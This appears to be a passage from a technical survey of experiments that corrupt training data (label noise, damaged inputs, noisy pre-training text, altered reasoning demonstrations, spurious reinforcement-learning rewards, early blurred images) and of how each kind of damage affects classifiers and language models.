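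The results for small datasets are less precise than they appear in the table. Peng and Jin report clean CIFAR-10 accuracies of 95.3%, 94.2% and 93.9% from different sets of runs with the same settings, so differences of about one percentage point may be due to chance.

### How the scoring affects the comparison

Much of the contrast between model families comes from how each one is scored. Suppose a language model fits its noisy training data perfectly, so that it models language as well as before but assigns a share e of its probability to random tokens. Every real token's probability is then about (1 − e) times what it was, which adds −ln(1 − e) to the loss. With e = 50% this is 0.69, so the clean loss of 2.87 would rise to 3.56, and the actual loss was 3.59. The probability correctly assigned to noise can therefore explain almost all of the increase, and very little of it need come from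 modelling language less well.

By the same reasoning, the diffusion models should do worse. If half of the pictures labeled "cat" show something else, a generator that learns the data perfectly will draw a cat only half of the time when asked for one. On CIFAR-10, this would lower the share of generated pictures that match the requested label from 94% to about 47%, and the actual share was 41%. A classifier avoids the problem because it names only the most likely category, which is still the correct one when the errors are random. GPT-2 would also look fragile if a tester sampled tokens from its predicted probabilities, since about half of the tokens would be random.

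This does not fully explain the result on CIFAR-100, where learning the noisy data perfectly would have left about 33% of the pictures matching, but only 17% did. With 100 categories and few examples of each, the noise also made the link between label and picture harder to learn.

The ImageNet-1000 result needs similar caution. The classifier improved slightly with half of the labels wrong, but it also trained for 600 epochs instead of 300, and Peng and Jin attribute the gain to the extra training. They therefore repeated the test with a fixed training budget, in which wrong answers replace correct ones. The last column here is the clean GPT-2 loss plus −ln(1 − e).

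| Wrong answers | ImageNet-1000 accuracy | GPT-2 test loss | Loss expected from perfect learning of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.8% | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| 9.1% | 73.0% | 2.98 | 2.96 |
| 23.1% | 72.3% | 3.16 | 3.13 |
| 33.3% | 71.9% | 3.35 | 3.27 |
| 50% | 71.1% | 3.65 | 3.56 |

The ImageNet classifier lost 2.7 points, so its robustness does not depend on the extra training. GPT-2 ended only 0.06 worse than with the larger budget, although it was trained on half as many correct answers.

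It is unclear whether the wrong labels in the ImageNet runs stayed fixed throughout training. Peng and Jin describe their errors as dynamic, which suggests that each image's label was drawn again every time the image was used. At 50% noise, each image would then have had its correct label in about half of the epochs, which is much easier to learn from than a permanent wrong label. But no network could match more than about half of such changing labels, and the reported training accuracy was 66.9%. Either the wrong labels stayed fixed, or the training accuracy was measured against the correct labels.

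### Averaging and larger batches

A training program adjusts the weights after each batch, a small group of examples. Each example has a gradient, which determines the direction in which that example would change the weights, and the program averages the gradients in the batch. Peng and Jin compared the gradients of correct and wrong examples in an untrained GPT-2, using a similarity score that is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. The similarity averaged 0.52 between two correct examples and about 0 between two wrong ones. Correct examples therefore change the weights in roughly the same direction, while the effects of random errors partly cancel.

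The sum of n gradients grows in proportion to n if they all point the same way, but only with √n if they are unrelated. Larger batches should therefore favor the correct examples. With half the answers wrong, the ratio of the correct examples' combined gradient to that of the wrong ones rose from 2.96 to 3.83 when the batch grew from four examples to eight. Peng and Jin measured this in one layer, before any training, so the results are weak evidence about later stages.

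Some of the full training runs also needed larger batches. With the original batch size, GPT-2 failed to converge at error rates of 33% and 50%. Peng and Jin doubled the batch size at 33% and made it twelve times as large at 50%, with correspondingly fewer updates. At 50%, training on a 100-category subset of ImageNet required batches four times as large, while training on the full ImageNet required no increase. Rolnick and colleagues had already found that larger batches helped on MNIST. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, increasing the label noise no longer lowered accuracy.

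A tester who retrains with unchanged settings could therefore get a much worse result than Peng and Jin did. Because the batch size is part of the learning algorithm, the GPT-2 result at 50% noise shows how well a suitably adjusted algorithm can tolerate noise, not how well the original does.

Peng and Jin give two broader reasons for the differences between models. One is the total amount of correct information in the training set. This would explain why the full ImageNet, with 1.28 million images, withstood noise that lowered scores by 12 points on its 10-category subset and 19 points on its 100-category subset. But the subsets also have fewer categories, and Peng and Jin did not vary the number of categories separately from the amount of correct information.

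The other reason is how far the input determines the answer. A photograph largely determines its label, but the label "cat" determines very little about a picture. To test this, they trained similar models to translate short passages and to summarize long news articles, and replaced half of the target texts with the output of a poorly trained model. As they had predicted, the loss rose more for translation (31.5%) than for summarization (17.9%). This evidence is suggestive at best, because the tasks differ in many ways besides input length. The percentages also exaggerate the gap, because summarization started from a higher loss; the absolute increases were 0.80 for translation and 0.61 for summarization.

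### How much label information survives

Peng and Jin also calculate how much a noisy label reveals about the true one. Assume n equally common categories and an error rate e, with errors spread evenly over the wrong categories. The share of the label information that noise destroys is then

Loss = [−(1 − e) log₂(1 − e) − e log₂ e + e log₂(n − 1)] / log₂ n

The denominator is the information in a perfect label, in bits. The first two terms of the numerator measure the uncertainty about whether a label is right. The third measures the uncertainty about which category is correct if the label is wrong.

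With half of the labels wrong, the first two terms add up to 1 bit. For ten categories, the third term is 0.5 × log₂ 9 = 1.58 bits, and a perfect label holds log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The labels therefore lose 2.58/3.32, or 78%, of their information. For a thousand categories, the same calculation gives a loss of (1 + 4.98)/9.97, or 60%. A label that is right half of the time carries more information when there are more categories, because it has more alternatives to rule out.

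Labels contain no information about the inputs when the error rate is (n − 1)/n and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong categories. With ten categories, that rate is 90%, and a photograph of a cat is labelled "cat" 10% of the time and "ship", or any other wrong category, equally often. Zhang and colleagues created this condition by assigning every label at random. Above that rate, labels become informative again. For example, if there are two categories and every label is wrong, reversing them all recovers the correct labels.

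The formula describes a single label and does not predict accuracy. In Rolnick and colleagues' hardest MNIST test, noise destroyed about 99.98% of the information in the average label, but there were so many labels that the network still reached 91% accuracy. By the same formula, 50% noise destroys less of the information in a CIFAR-100 label than in a CIFAR-10 label (65% against 78%). Yet the CIFAR-100 classifier, which had far fewer training images per category, lost 17 points of accuracy, while the CIFAR-10 classifier lost 10.

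### Damaged inputs with correct labels

With attribute noise, the labels stay correct but the images are damaged. Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained small networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. They applied replacement noise with probability p to the training images and tested the networks on clean ones. At p = 80%, accuracy was still about 70% or more on all three datasets. It fell to the 10% expected from guessing only when p was close to 100%.

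Averaging explains most of this. Suppose a pixel's brightness is 0.9 in one category and 0.1 in another. After 80% replacement noise, its average brightness is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58 in the first category and 0.42 in the second. In a single image, the pixel varies by about 0.3 around these averages, so it does little to distinguish the categories. Over 5,000 images per category, the uncertainty of each average shrinks to about 0.004, and the difference of 0.16 becomes clear.

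As mentioned earlier, very wide networks trained under heavy noise in effect pick the nearest category average. Tahmassebpur and colleagues' argument for this assumes that the images all have the same average brightness and contrast, and it goes as follows:

1. A very wide network trained to minimize squared error behaves like a weighted vote. Its score for a category depends on the labels of the training images and on how similar each of these images is to the new one.
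2. The similarity depends on the overlap of two images, the average over all pixels of one image's value multiplied by the other's.
3. Under heavy noise, the overlap between a clean new image and a noisy training image is (1 − p) times its overlap with the clean original, plus a random error. The random error is small if the images have many pixels.
4. The noisy training images hardly resemble one another. The network has no reason to treat any of them as special, so all of them get the same weight in the vote.
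5. The score for a category is therefore the sum of the new image's overlaps with all the training images in that category. Adding up these overlaps is equivalent to comparing the new image with the category's average image, and the random errors partly cancel.

Write xₖ for pixel k of the new image, x̄ₖⁱ for the average of that pixel in category i, x̄ₖ for its average over the whole training set, and d for the number of pixels. The network picks the category with the highest value of

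(1/d) Σₖ xₖ(x̄ₖⁱ − x̄ₖ)

These are averages of the clean images, which the network never saw. The number of layers and the exact kind of noise affect the size of the scores but not this rule.

The strength of the signal relative to the random errors also follows from the calculation. With N training images in C categories, it is proportional to

(1 − p)² × d × N/C

Raising the noise from 80% to 90% halves 1 − p and so divides this ratio by four, which four times as many images per category would offset. Tahmassebpur and colleagues tested the effect of N and d at 97% noise with networks 2,048 neurons wide. On logarithmic axes, the ratio should rise with a slope of 1 as N × d grows, and they measured a slope of 1.03.

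The predicted scores also matched these networks' average outputs almost exactly at 97% noise, but visibly less well below about 90%, so the small networks at 80% noise were doing somewhat more than comparing averages. Success also depends on the data, as Tahmassebpur and colleagues acknowledge. Digits are centered and similar in size, so the average 3 still looks like a 3. Photos of cats in any position and color would have an average much like that of dog photos, and a network that relied on averages would do badly.

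In the grid of training and test noise described earlier, every network did best on clean test images. The comparison with averages also helps explain this result, because a clean digit overlaps more with the average of its category than a noisy one does. For a given level of test noise, the best training noise was about as strong, but a user may not know the test level in advance. If every test level from 0 to 100% counts equally, training at about 65% noise gives the best overall accuracy for these networks and digits. Less training noise is better for a user who expects mostly clean images.

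### Systematic errors

All the noise so far was random. Random errors point in different directions, so averaging removes them, but errors that follow a pattern can reinforce each other. Peng and Jin repeated their classifier test with a fixed confusion pattern, in which every wrong label was the next category in the list.

| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, systematic | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, systematic |
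|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 79.0% | 75.5% |
| 9.1% | 95.1% | 94.2% | 77.3% | 75.8% |
| 23.1% | 90.2% | 91.3% | 67.7% | 74.1% |
| 33.3% | 89.2% | 88.0% | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 40.7% | 61.7% | 33.4% |

Peng and Jin emphasize the collapse in the last row. At 50%, the correct label and the single wrong one are equally common, so even a perfect learner can only guess between them. Below that rate, the systematic errors did about as much harm as random ones, and at 23% they did less. Rolnick and colleagues found much the same on MNIST. With 20 noisy labels for every correct one, the distribution of the wrong labels made little difference until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one.

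Lost information cannot explain the collapse. When half of the CIFAR-10 labels move to the next category, each label leaves two possible categories, so 1 bit of the original 3.32 is lost, or 30%. Random errors at the same rate destroy 78%. Someone who knew the pattern could make good use of labels with systematic errors, but ordinary training is not given the pattern and gives equal weight to correct and shifted labels.

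Systematic errors can do more harm well before the tie if there is little training data. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a text model with 395 million weights to choose among named options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. With 2,818 training examples and clean labels, the model reached 86.9% accuracy. They then changed some of the labels, either to a random wrong option or to the wrong option that models trained on clean labels ranked highest.

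| Changed labels | Points lost, random option | Points lost, most plausible wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | not reported |
| 20% | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| 40% | 8.7 | not reported |

At 20%, the correct label was still by far the most common, but the systematic errors did more than twice as much harm. Each figure comes from a single run on artificial messages, and the loss of 0.2 points could be due to chance. Khan and Misri also used the test examples to find the most plausible wrong options, which may have exaggerated the effect. They did not try a fixed but implausible wrong option, so the extra harm could come from the errors' consistency, their plausibility or both.

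Errors in medical image labels show a similar difference. In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) used 500 heart ultrasound images on which people had outlined three structures. The researchers made some outlines incomplete, enlarged or shrank others, and gave some structures the label of a neighboring one. Random errors had little effect on the outlines drawn by a network trained on these images. Systematic errors, such as always shrinking the outlines, did more damage, although the network still performed fairly well when trained on incomplete outlines.

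Islam and colleagues also tried to repair the training data. Their program looked for examples whose gradients varied unusually from epoch to epoch and replaced their outlines with the network's own recent predictions. They measured how well the damaged outlines overlapped with the originals, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The repair raised the overlap from 0.52 to 0.87 when an eighth of the images had systematic boundary errors, but only to 0.54 when half did. When a systematic error is common enough, the network learns it, so the faulty examples no longer stand out and the network's predictions contain the same error.

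Systematic label errors can do less harm than random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested a model that rates answers on an ordered scale by giving each answer a score and learning the thresholds that separate one rating from the next. Shifting the training ratings consistently in one direction barely affected the model's results on clean data, because the thresholds shifted with the ratings and the order of the answers stayed the same. Random changes to the ratings destroyed that order, and the harm grew steadily as more ratings were changed.

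Whether random or systematic noise is the better test depends on the mistakes in real data. Khan and Misri had a second language model label their test examples independently, and it disagreed with the original labels on 3.5% of them. In 16 of the 33 disagreements about which option to choose, it picked the same plausible wrong option that their systematic noise used. Going by their noise experiments, a 3.5% error rate would lower the score by about 0.1 points if the errors were random and 1.3 points if they were all of the plausible kind.

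## Damaged text, demonstrations and rewards in training

Language models usually learn in stages. In pre-training, they learn to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Developers then fine-tune them on demonstrations, which are sample questions with good answers, and often add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own good answers. A tester can damage the data at any stage, but results from the later stages are harder to interpret because the model already has skills it did not learn from the damaged data.

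### Random tokens in pre-training text

Text collected from the web contains gibberish, such as wrongly decoded pages. To imitate this, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, mixed sequences of random tokens into OpenWebText, a public collection of 8 billion tokens. The random tokens made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. They then trained networks with the same design and size as the smallest GPT-2 and tested them on clean text.

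With Ru and colleagues' gibberish, which was separate from the real text, the next-token loss rose by only 0.2% at 5% noise and about 1% at 20% noise. A few tokens of context show whether a passage is gibberish, so a network can learn to expect random tokens there without changing its predictions for real text. The loss of Peng and Jin's GPT-2 rose much more, by about 10% at 23% noise, because their random tokens replaced the correct answers inside ordinary text.

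Ru and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Let α be the share of noise, and let p_c and p_n be the typical probabilities that a model trained on clean data gives to the next token in clean text and in noise. Suppose that fitting the noise lowers p_c by a small amount ε and raises p_n by ε/k. This trade doesn't lower the total training loss if

α ≤ kp_n / (p_c + kp_n)

With invented values of p_c = 0.06, p_n = 0.00002 and k = 1,000, the limit is 0.02/0.08, or 25%. Below this limit, the best model for the mixed data is also the best model for the clean data. The argument covers only the ideal end point of training, not how training gets there.

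It also predicts that noise does less harm when it is easier to learn (a higher p_n). The researchers tested this with 5% noise drawn mostly from about 2,000 of the vocabulary's 50,000 tokens. The loss on clean text was lower than with 5% noise drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary.

A lower loss did not guarantee better results on other tasks. Ru and colleagues froze the networks and trained small classifiers on their internal features, for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. The table gives the average accuracy on four tasks.

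| Noise in pre-training | Linear classifier | Small neural network as classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| 5%, evenly spread | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| 20%, evenly spread | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| 5%, concentrated | 69.8% | 71.1% |

Next-token loss measures a network's final predictions, but the classifiers use its internal features, so two networks can predict text equally well even if a simple classifier can separate the features of one more easily. The evidence for harm is weak, though. Accuracy fell only when the noise was concentrated and the classifier was linear, more than half of the fall came from one of the four tasks, and each kind of noise had only one pre-trained network.

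As a repair, Ru and colleagues propose adding slight random noise to the features while training the classifier, along with a penalty that grows with the difference between the average gradients from the original and noisy features. This pushes the classifier toward solutions that small disturbances barely affect. The method raised the linear classifier's accuracy by 0.9 points after pre-training with concentrated noise, but also by 0.7 points after clean pre-training, so it seems to aid training in general rather than remedy noisy text specifically.

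### Missing data and the saturating curve

In *Navigating Data Corruption in Machine Learning*, Liu and Ma (2025) damaged the training examples in two very different tasks. In the language task, they hid each word of the training sentences with probability p and trained classifiers on top of BERT, an older language model whose weights they kept fixed. The score is the average over eight benchmarks after subtracting the score expected from guessing.

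In the traffic task, a network learned to control the lights at a simulated intersection through reinforcement learning. Every six seconds it chose which lanes got a green light, and its reward was higher when queues were shorter. Each vehicle went undetected with probability p.

| Missing data | Language score | Traffic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.467 | 410 |
| 20% | 0.446 | 396 |
| 50% | 0.391 | 376 |
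| 80% | 0.238 | 293 |
| 90% | 0.165 | 232 |

Both scores fall slowly at first and then steeply. Liu and Ma fitted them with the curve

S = a(1 − e^(−λ(1−p)))

where S is the score, 1 − p is the share of the data that is intact, and a and λ are constants. They explain the shape by assuming that the score depends on how many useful patterns the model finds. If a pattern occurs λ times on average in the full data, it occurs about λ(1 − p) times in the damaged data, and the chance that it never occurs is e^(−λ(1−p)). The first intact examples reveal many new patterns, while later ones mostly repeat known patterns, so the curve flattens.

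The fit was very close for language (λ = 3.5) and looser for traffic (λ = 7.5). A larger λ means that the curve stays flat for longer, although Liu and Ma interpret it as a sign that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to damage. With half of the data missing, the language score fell by 16% and the traffic score by 8%. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a language score of zero means guessing, while a traffic score of zero means an average queue of 80 vehicles.

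Their evidence on inserted noise is stronger. They randomly changed whether each small section of road was recorded as occupied or empty, and they also disturbed the rewards. The controller did worse than lights on a fixed schedule once the noise exceeded 10%, whereas with undetected vehicles it beat the schedule until about 80% were missing. Training also became unstable, and Liu and Ma attribute the large swings in performance to errors that build up over successive decisions. In reinforcement learning, a model's actions also determine which situations it learns from next, so bad decisions can produce worse training data.

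However, 10% noise is a much larger change than 10% missing vehicles. The controller observed over 900 sections of road, and if most were empty, 10% noise would have added nearly 50 vehicles that did not exist.

The harm from missing data also depended on which data were missing. Liu and Ma hid the far end of each 400-meter lane, as if a camera could not see that far. Performance dropped sharply only when they hid more than 70% of the lane.

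### Wrong answers about images

Visual instruction tuning teaches a language model to answer questions about images. In *Corrupted but Not Broken*, Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write wrong answers for the training data, such as "2" for the number of giraffes in a picture of three. They put these into 60% of 100,000 training examples and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model they built on an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Its average score on 11 benchmarks fell from 61.7 to 39.1.

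A model trained on only the 40,000 correct examples scored 59.3, so having fewer correct examples accounts for 2.4 of the 22.6 lost points, and the wrong answers account for the rest. This is expected because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so when 60% of the answers are wrong, the wrong answer is more common than the right one. The accuracy of classifiers trained on systematic label errors had already collapsed when wrong labels were as common as right ones.

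Gou and colleagues found several signs that the model could still answer correctly. When they put the wrong answers into every type of task except one, the model did about as well on the undamaged type as a model trained on clean data. They also estimated each weight's influence by multiplying it by its gradient, and looked for weights that mattered for the wrong examples but not for the correct ones. Setting 1.39% of the weights to zero raised the score from 39.1 to 57.1, which recovered about 80% of the lost score. Further training on clean examples also helped, but it could have taught the model new skills, so the result from zeroing weights is better evidence that the damage was reversible.

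The models trained on partly wrong data were also better than the clean one at recognizing wrong answers. Gou and colleagues showed each model a question and a response and asked whether the response was correct. Half of the responses were wrong. They then selected the responses that these models rated most likely to be correct, taking enough to include a quarter of all the correct ones. Over 90% of the selected responses were correct. A common alternative, which selects the examples that a model finds easiest to predict, was right less than 70% of the time when half of the training answers were wrong.

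Bayes' rule helps explain this. Write x for the image and question, and y for the response:

P(correct | x, y) = 1 − P(wrong | x) × P(y | x, wrong) / P(y | x)

To estimate P(y | x, wrong), the researchers asked the model for an incorrect answer and recorded the probability it gave to y. For wrong responses, this probability rose sharply after training with 10% wrong answers. The probability of the same responses to an ordinary question, P(y | x), rose much less because the correct examples counteracted the increase. The fraction therefore grew, and wrong responses became easier to recognize. With more wrong answers in training, P(y | x) rose closer to P(y | x, wrong), and the advantage shrank.

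The researchers used this ability to clean the data. A model trained with 50% wrong answers selected the examples it identified as correct, and the researchers then trained it further on those. Its score rose from 49.1 to 60.2, close to the 61.7 of the model trained on clean data. The method didn't work for the smallest model, which had half a billion weights. GPT-4o wrote all the wrong answers, so human mistakes may be harder to recognize.

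### Errors in worked solutions

Demonstrations for reasoning models include the working as well as the answer, which gives testers more to damage. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions to mathematics problems. Another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, had written the solutions, which included false starts, checks and corrections. The researchers altered the solutions in various ways, retrained the model on each altered set, and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

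| Training solutions | Average accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66.3% | 0 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% | 3.2 |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% | 2.1 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% | 4.3 |
| 100% of digits random | 2.7% | 63.6 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% | 3.3 |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3% | 4.0 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% | 9.1 |
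| 100% of steps shuffled | 56.1% | 10.2 |
| 100% of steps deleted | 49.5% | 16.8 |
| Extra steps inserted, strongest setting | 44.5% | 21.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a solution matters much more than the content of its steps. But the model already scored 56.7% before this training, so the unaltered solutions added only 9.6 points. It is more informative to divide the loss by this gain. If M is the model before fine-tuning, then

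Share of the gain lost = [Acc(A(D), X) − Acc(A(TₛD), X)] / [Acc(A(D), X) − Acc(M, X)]

Training on solutions with wrong answers lost a third of the gain (3.2 of 9.6), and randomizing 70% of the digits lost 45%. These losses aren't minimal, but shuffling all the steps wiped out the whole gain.

The smaller losses are also uncertain. One of the benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions but counts for a quarter of the average. After training on wrong answers, the model got three fewer of those questions right, which accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost. Removing 20% of the keywords apparently did more harm than removing 50%, which is probably due to chance. The losses from heavy shuffling are more reliable because accuracy also fell by 7 to 9 points on the two largest benchmarks.

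"Wrong answers" is also a milder deformation than it sounds, since a long solution can be mostly correct and still end in a wrong answer. The digit results show that content does matter. If 70% of the digits are replaced at random, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time (30% left unchanged plus 7% replaced by chance with the same digit), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. The model can therefore learn to prefer the correct digit, just as classifiers learned from labels that were mostly wrong. At 100%, every digit is equally common, and the model learns to write random numbers.

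The tests with deleted steps show that a model can learn the style of reasoning without the skill. The researchers always kept the final write-up of the solution, but when they deleted all the exploratory steps before it, fine-tuning made the model less accurate. With 67% of the steps deleted, the model used words such as "wait" 45 times as often as it had before fine-tuning and wrote nine times as much, but it was still less accurate.

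### Random and wrong rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely, without needing worked solutions. A tester can damage the rewards while leaving the problems intact.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pre-trained extensively on mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style problems.

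| An answer earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the model's most common earlier answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A random draw with a 50% chance says so | 21.4 |
| It puts something in the required answer box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. The effect depended heavily on the model. Random and wrong rewards rarely helped Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

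Shao and colleagues' main explanation is that training strengthened a useful behavior the model already had. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and then predicted its output, although it could not run the code. It solved 60.9% of the problems where it did this and 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in over 90% of its answers.

Other tests partly support this explanation. Making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without training, while the same sentence lowered a Llama model's accuracy by over 20 points. When answers containing Python could no longer earn a reward, the reward for using the answer box stopped helping. But wrong rewards still raised the MATH-500 score by as much as before, so writing code can't be the whole explanation.

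It is also unclear how a random reward could strengthen any particular habit. The algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of other answers to the same problem:

Advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With random rewards, the advantage averages zero for every answer, so these changes should cancel out.

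Shao and colleagues argue that a safety limit called clipping prevents this. GRPO stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by more than a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 90% would reach the upper limit at 108%, which is impossible, so nothing stops the upward pushes. The downward pushes stop at 72%. A token with a probability of 1% can reach both limits, at 1.2% and 0.8%. Random pushes therefore tend to favor tokens that were already likely. When the researchers switched clipping off, the consistent improvement disappeared, although some runs improved by chance.

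In the revised version of February 2026, Shao and colleagues emphasize this mechanism and state that such gains do not reflect "genuine capability improvements."

### Memorized test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the experiment and also found that random and wrong rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not a Llama model. They suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems in pre-training. To check, they gave each model the first 60% of every MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. On a benchmark published later, it completed none of the problems.

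Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on these problems, random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined its accuracy. They conclude that spurious rewards had mainly helped the model to recall memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis and examines how such training might trigger recall.

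The memorization is well documented, but the arithmetic test does not prove that it caused the gains. Long arithmetic expressions differ from MATH-500 problems in kind as well as in age, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Two editions of the AIME competition make a better comparison. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 problems by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, written after the model's training data ended, the rewards other than correct ones changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. This is what we would expect if memorization caused the gains, although each edition has only 30 problems.

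Wu and colleagues also question the score measured before training. Qwen's base models did much worse when the prompt used the standard chat format, which they had not learned. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the accuracy it had without that format. Shao and colleagues had also found that adding meaningless filler text to the prompt could raise the initial score considerably. A poorly chosen prompt can therefore lower the initial score enough that almost any training appears to help.

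Later studies suggest that neither Python nor memorized problems explain every case. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two types of task, Operation and Counterfactual, although the model almost never wrote code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave random rewards to an OLMo-2 model trained on strings of random tokens instead of problems. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a math problem. There was no problem to remember or solve, so the instruction itself must have affected what the model learned, probably by prompting mathematical habits that some random updates then strengthened. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

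Researchers also disagree about the role of clipping. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are and does not supply a useful learning signal. The October 2026 review *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Its three possible explanations are clipping, memorized test problems and the strength of the starting model.

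### When damage appears harmless

If damaging the training data appears to do no harm, training may not have relied on the damaged part, or the test may be unable to detect the harm. The first explanation probably applies to the traffic lights, since distant vehicles matter little for the next few seconds. The second may apply to Qwen on MATH-500, because a model that has memorized many of the answers can score well without having learned any mathematics from its rewards.

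A tester can distinguish these explanations by including a deformation that should harm the model. Rewarding only wrong answers ruined the model on Wu and colleagues' new arithmetic problems, so that test could clearly detect bad training. On MATH-500, rewarding wrong answers raised the score by 24 points, so a tester should be suspicious of any other result from that combination of model and benchmark.

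Another check is to increase the damage until nothing useful remains. If Li and colleagues had stopped after randomizing 70% of the digits, the numbers in the solutions would have seemed almost irrelevant.

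## Deforming the data for only part of training

The experiments described so far used damaged training data in every epoch. If a tester damages the data in only some epochs, the network often recovers, but several experiments have found lasting harm from damage that ended long before training did.

The idea comes from biology, where a critical period is a stretch of early life in which a temporary sensory problem does permanent harm. For example, a kitten with one eye covered during this period permanently loses vision in that eye. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) showed that image networks can behave similarly, even though the usual explanation for critical periods, that the brain becomes less adaptable with age, cannot apply to an artificial network.

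### Blur in the first epochs

Achille and colleagues shrank the CIFAR-10 training photographs from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged them back, which removed the small details. They trained a network on these blurred photographs for the first t₀ epochs and then on the originals for another 160. Every run, including the baseline where t₀ was 0, therefore had the same number of epochs on the originals.

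If the blur continued beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network did not fully recover, and its final error was up to three times the baseline's.

This design can't separate the effect of the blur's timing from that of its length, because a blur that ends later also lasts longer. Achille and colleagues therefore also blurred the images for a fixed 40 epochs and varied when the blur started. The blur did the most harm when it started near epoch 30, while the network was still improving rapidly, and little or none when it started much later.

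They found similar critical periods in a ResNet, in a simpler network trained on handwritten digits, and with a different method of updating the weights. Deeper networks lost more accuracy.

### Which kinds of damage last

Some drastic changes to the early training data caused almost no lasting loss of accuracy. Achille and colleagues turned the images upside down in one test and consistently swapped the category names in another, so that every cat might be labeled "ship" and every ship "frog". The network soon reached its normal accuracy once the correct data returned. An upside-down photograph still has the edges and textures of the original, and swapped names require changes mainly in the last layer.

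Replacing the early images with pure random noise caused a smaller lasting loss of accuracy than blurring them did, even though blurred images contain some information about the photographs and noise contains none. Achille and colleagues explain that a network trained on blurred images learns something false, that images have no fine detail. It can learn to recognize many ships from broad areas of blue, and this partial solution still works on the sharp photographs. A network trained on noise can find no such solution, so it can only memorize which pattern goes with which label.

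The filters in the network's first layer support this explanation. When the network was trained on clean data, many of them responded to fine detail. After a long period of training on blurred data, all the filters were smooth, and they stayed smooth during the clean epochs that followed.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with a ResNet and found the same pattern. He then replaced the blur with standard deformations from the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, all at severity 5:

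| Lasting loss of accuracy | Early deformations |
|---|---|
| None | Changed brightness, stronger colors, spatter |
| Less than 2 points | Gaussian blur, defocus, motion blur, fog, frost, snow, impulse noise |
| More than 2 points | Large visible pixels, local stretching, JPEG compression, glass blur, Gaussian noise |

This isn't a strict ranking, even though the deformations share a severity number. At severity 5, Gaussian noise did more lasting harm than Gaussian blur or large pixels, but when Pawlak raised the severity to 9, it did the least of the three. We would expect this if images with some information left are more misleading than images with almost none.

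Early damage can also affect only some categories. When Pawlak deformed the early images of half the categories, the final network often confused the damaged categories with undamaged ones, but not the undamaged ones with each other. Overall accuracy can still be high, so a tester would need to check each category separately.

### Fisher information

To try to explain when the network is sensitive, Achille and colleagues used the Fisher information of its weights, which measures how much the network's predictions change if its weights change slightly.

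The full measure is a matrix with one row and one column for every weight, which is far too large to compute. Achille and colleagues therefore used its trace, the sum of the entries on its diagonal:

tr(F) = E ‖∇w log p(y|x, w)‖²

Here p(y|x, w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to label y for image x. The gradient ∇w lists how quickly the logarithm of that probability changes with each weight, and ‖…‖² is the sum of the squares of those rates. E is an average over training images and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions, not the true labels.

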